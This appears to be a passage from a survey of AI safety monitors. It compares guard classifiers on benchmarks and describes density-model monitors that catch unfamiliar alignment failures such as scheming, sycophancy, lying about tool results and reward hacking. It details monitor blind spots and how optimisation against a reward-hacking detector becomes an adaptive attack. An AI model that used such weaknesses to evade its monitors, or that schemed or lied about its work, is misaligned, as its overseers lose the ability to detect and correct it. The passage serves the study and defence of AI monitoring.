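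The table compares it with four discriminative guards. F1 depends on a fixed threshold, while the area under the precision–recall curve covers all thresholds. Both are averages over six datasets. The next column gives accuracy on harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. For the last column, Lek and colleagues paired the same safe answer with a safe prompt and an unsafe one, and measured how much more often the guard classified the answer as unsafe after the unsafe prompt.

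| Guard | F1 | Precision–recall area | Harmless prompts | Effect of unsafe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 84.9 | 92.7 | 87.9% | 6 points |
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 92.7 | 77.0% | 31 points |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 94.1 | 80.2% | 42 points |
| NemoGuard | 83.2 | 90.6 | 80.3% | 0.4 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.1 | 87.3 | 94.8% | 21 points |

The last two columns test for shortcuts. LLaDA-Guard relied much less on alarming words and on the prompt that came with an answer than WildGuard and Qwen3Guard did. It also had the best-calibrated probabilities of the 13 guards tested. But NemoGuard, a discriminative model, almost eliminated the prompt's influence simply by using separate instructions for judging prompts and answers.

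LLaDA-Guard has only a tiny lead in F1, and it trails Qwen3Guard on the measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. Part of its practical advantage may therefore come from a better-placed threshold, as with the generative classifier on CivilComments.

The compared systems also differ in base model and training data. Lek and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the scoring method by having the same trained network fill in the verdict directly, which lowered average F1 across five datasets by about four points. But they had trained that network to restore texts, not to predict verdicts. A fair test would retrain it for direct prediction on the same examples. They also didn't test LLaDA-Guard against an attack designed to defeat it.

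### Density models as monitors

Other monitors use a density model to flag unfamiliar conversations, in the hope of catching failures nobody anticipated. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on seven kinds of failure excluded from their training data, including scheming, extreme sycophancy and lying about the results of software tools. They set every monitor's threshold to flag 1% of familiar, safe conversations.

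Feng and colleagues added the scores from two density models to the guard's own. The first model was a Gaussian fitted to the guard's internal activations on safe conversations, and it measured unfamiliarity by Mahalanobis distance. The second was a language model trained on safe conversations, and it measured how improbable each new conversation was per token.

| Monitor | Unfamiliar failures caught | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
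|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard + text likelihood | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard + activation density | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard + both | 45.7% | 97.8% |

The guard alone caught 90.8% of familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so most of the loss on unfamiliar kinds remained. Using both density scores raised detection of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, from 46.3% to 70.0%. Every combination caught less than 10% of the cases of lying about tools or writing insecure code. In the tool cases, only a few tokens were unusual, and averaging over the whole conversation diluted them. Similarly, background pixels can hide an unfamiliar object from an image model.

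The Swahili result shows that treating unfamiliar inputs as unsafe can cause false alarms. The activation monitor flagged almost all of the Swahili conversations, which were translations of harmless ones. Adding 20 Swahili examples to its training data cut the false alarm rate to 7.6% without reducing the share of failures caught, but developers first have to discover which harmless inputs cause false alarms.

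The activation density also depended on features learned from labels. With activations from the original language model instead of the trained guard, the combined monitor caught only 39.4% of the failures, barely more than the guard alone. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes a more flexible density model, a normalizing flow trained on a language model's activations. An anomaly detector uses the flow's output as a feature.

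Developers can also use density models to look for reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that answers GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking were much further from the usual region of a reward model's latent space than normal answers were, again by Mahalanobis distance. A detector based on this distance could warn developers that a language model has begun to exploit the reward model. If they also penalise the language model for triggering the detector, optimising for high scores becomes an adaptive attack on it, because bad answers score better when their representations look ordinary. Deep Bayes's detector failed against that kind of attack on CIFAR-10.
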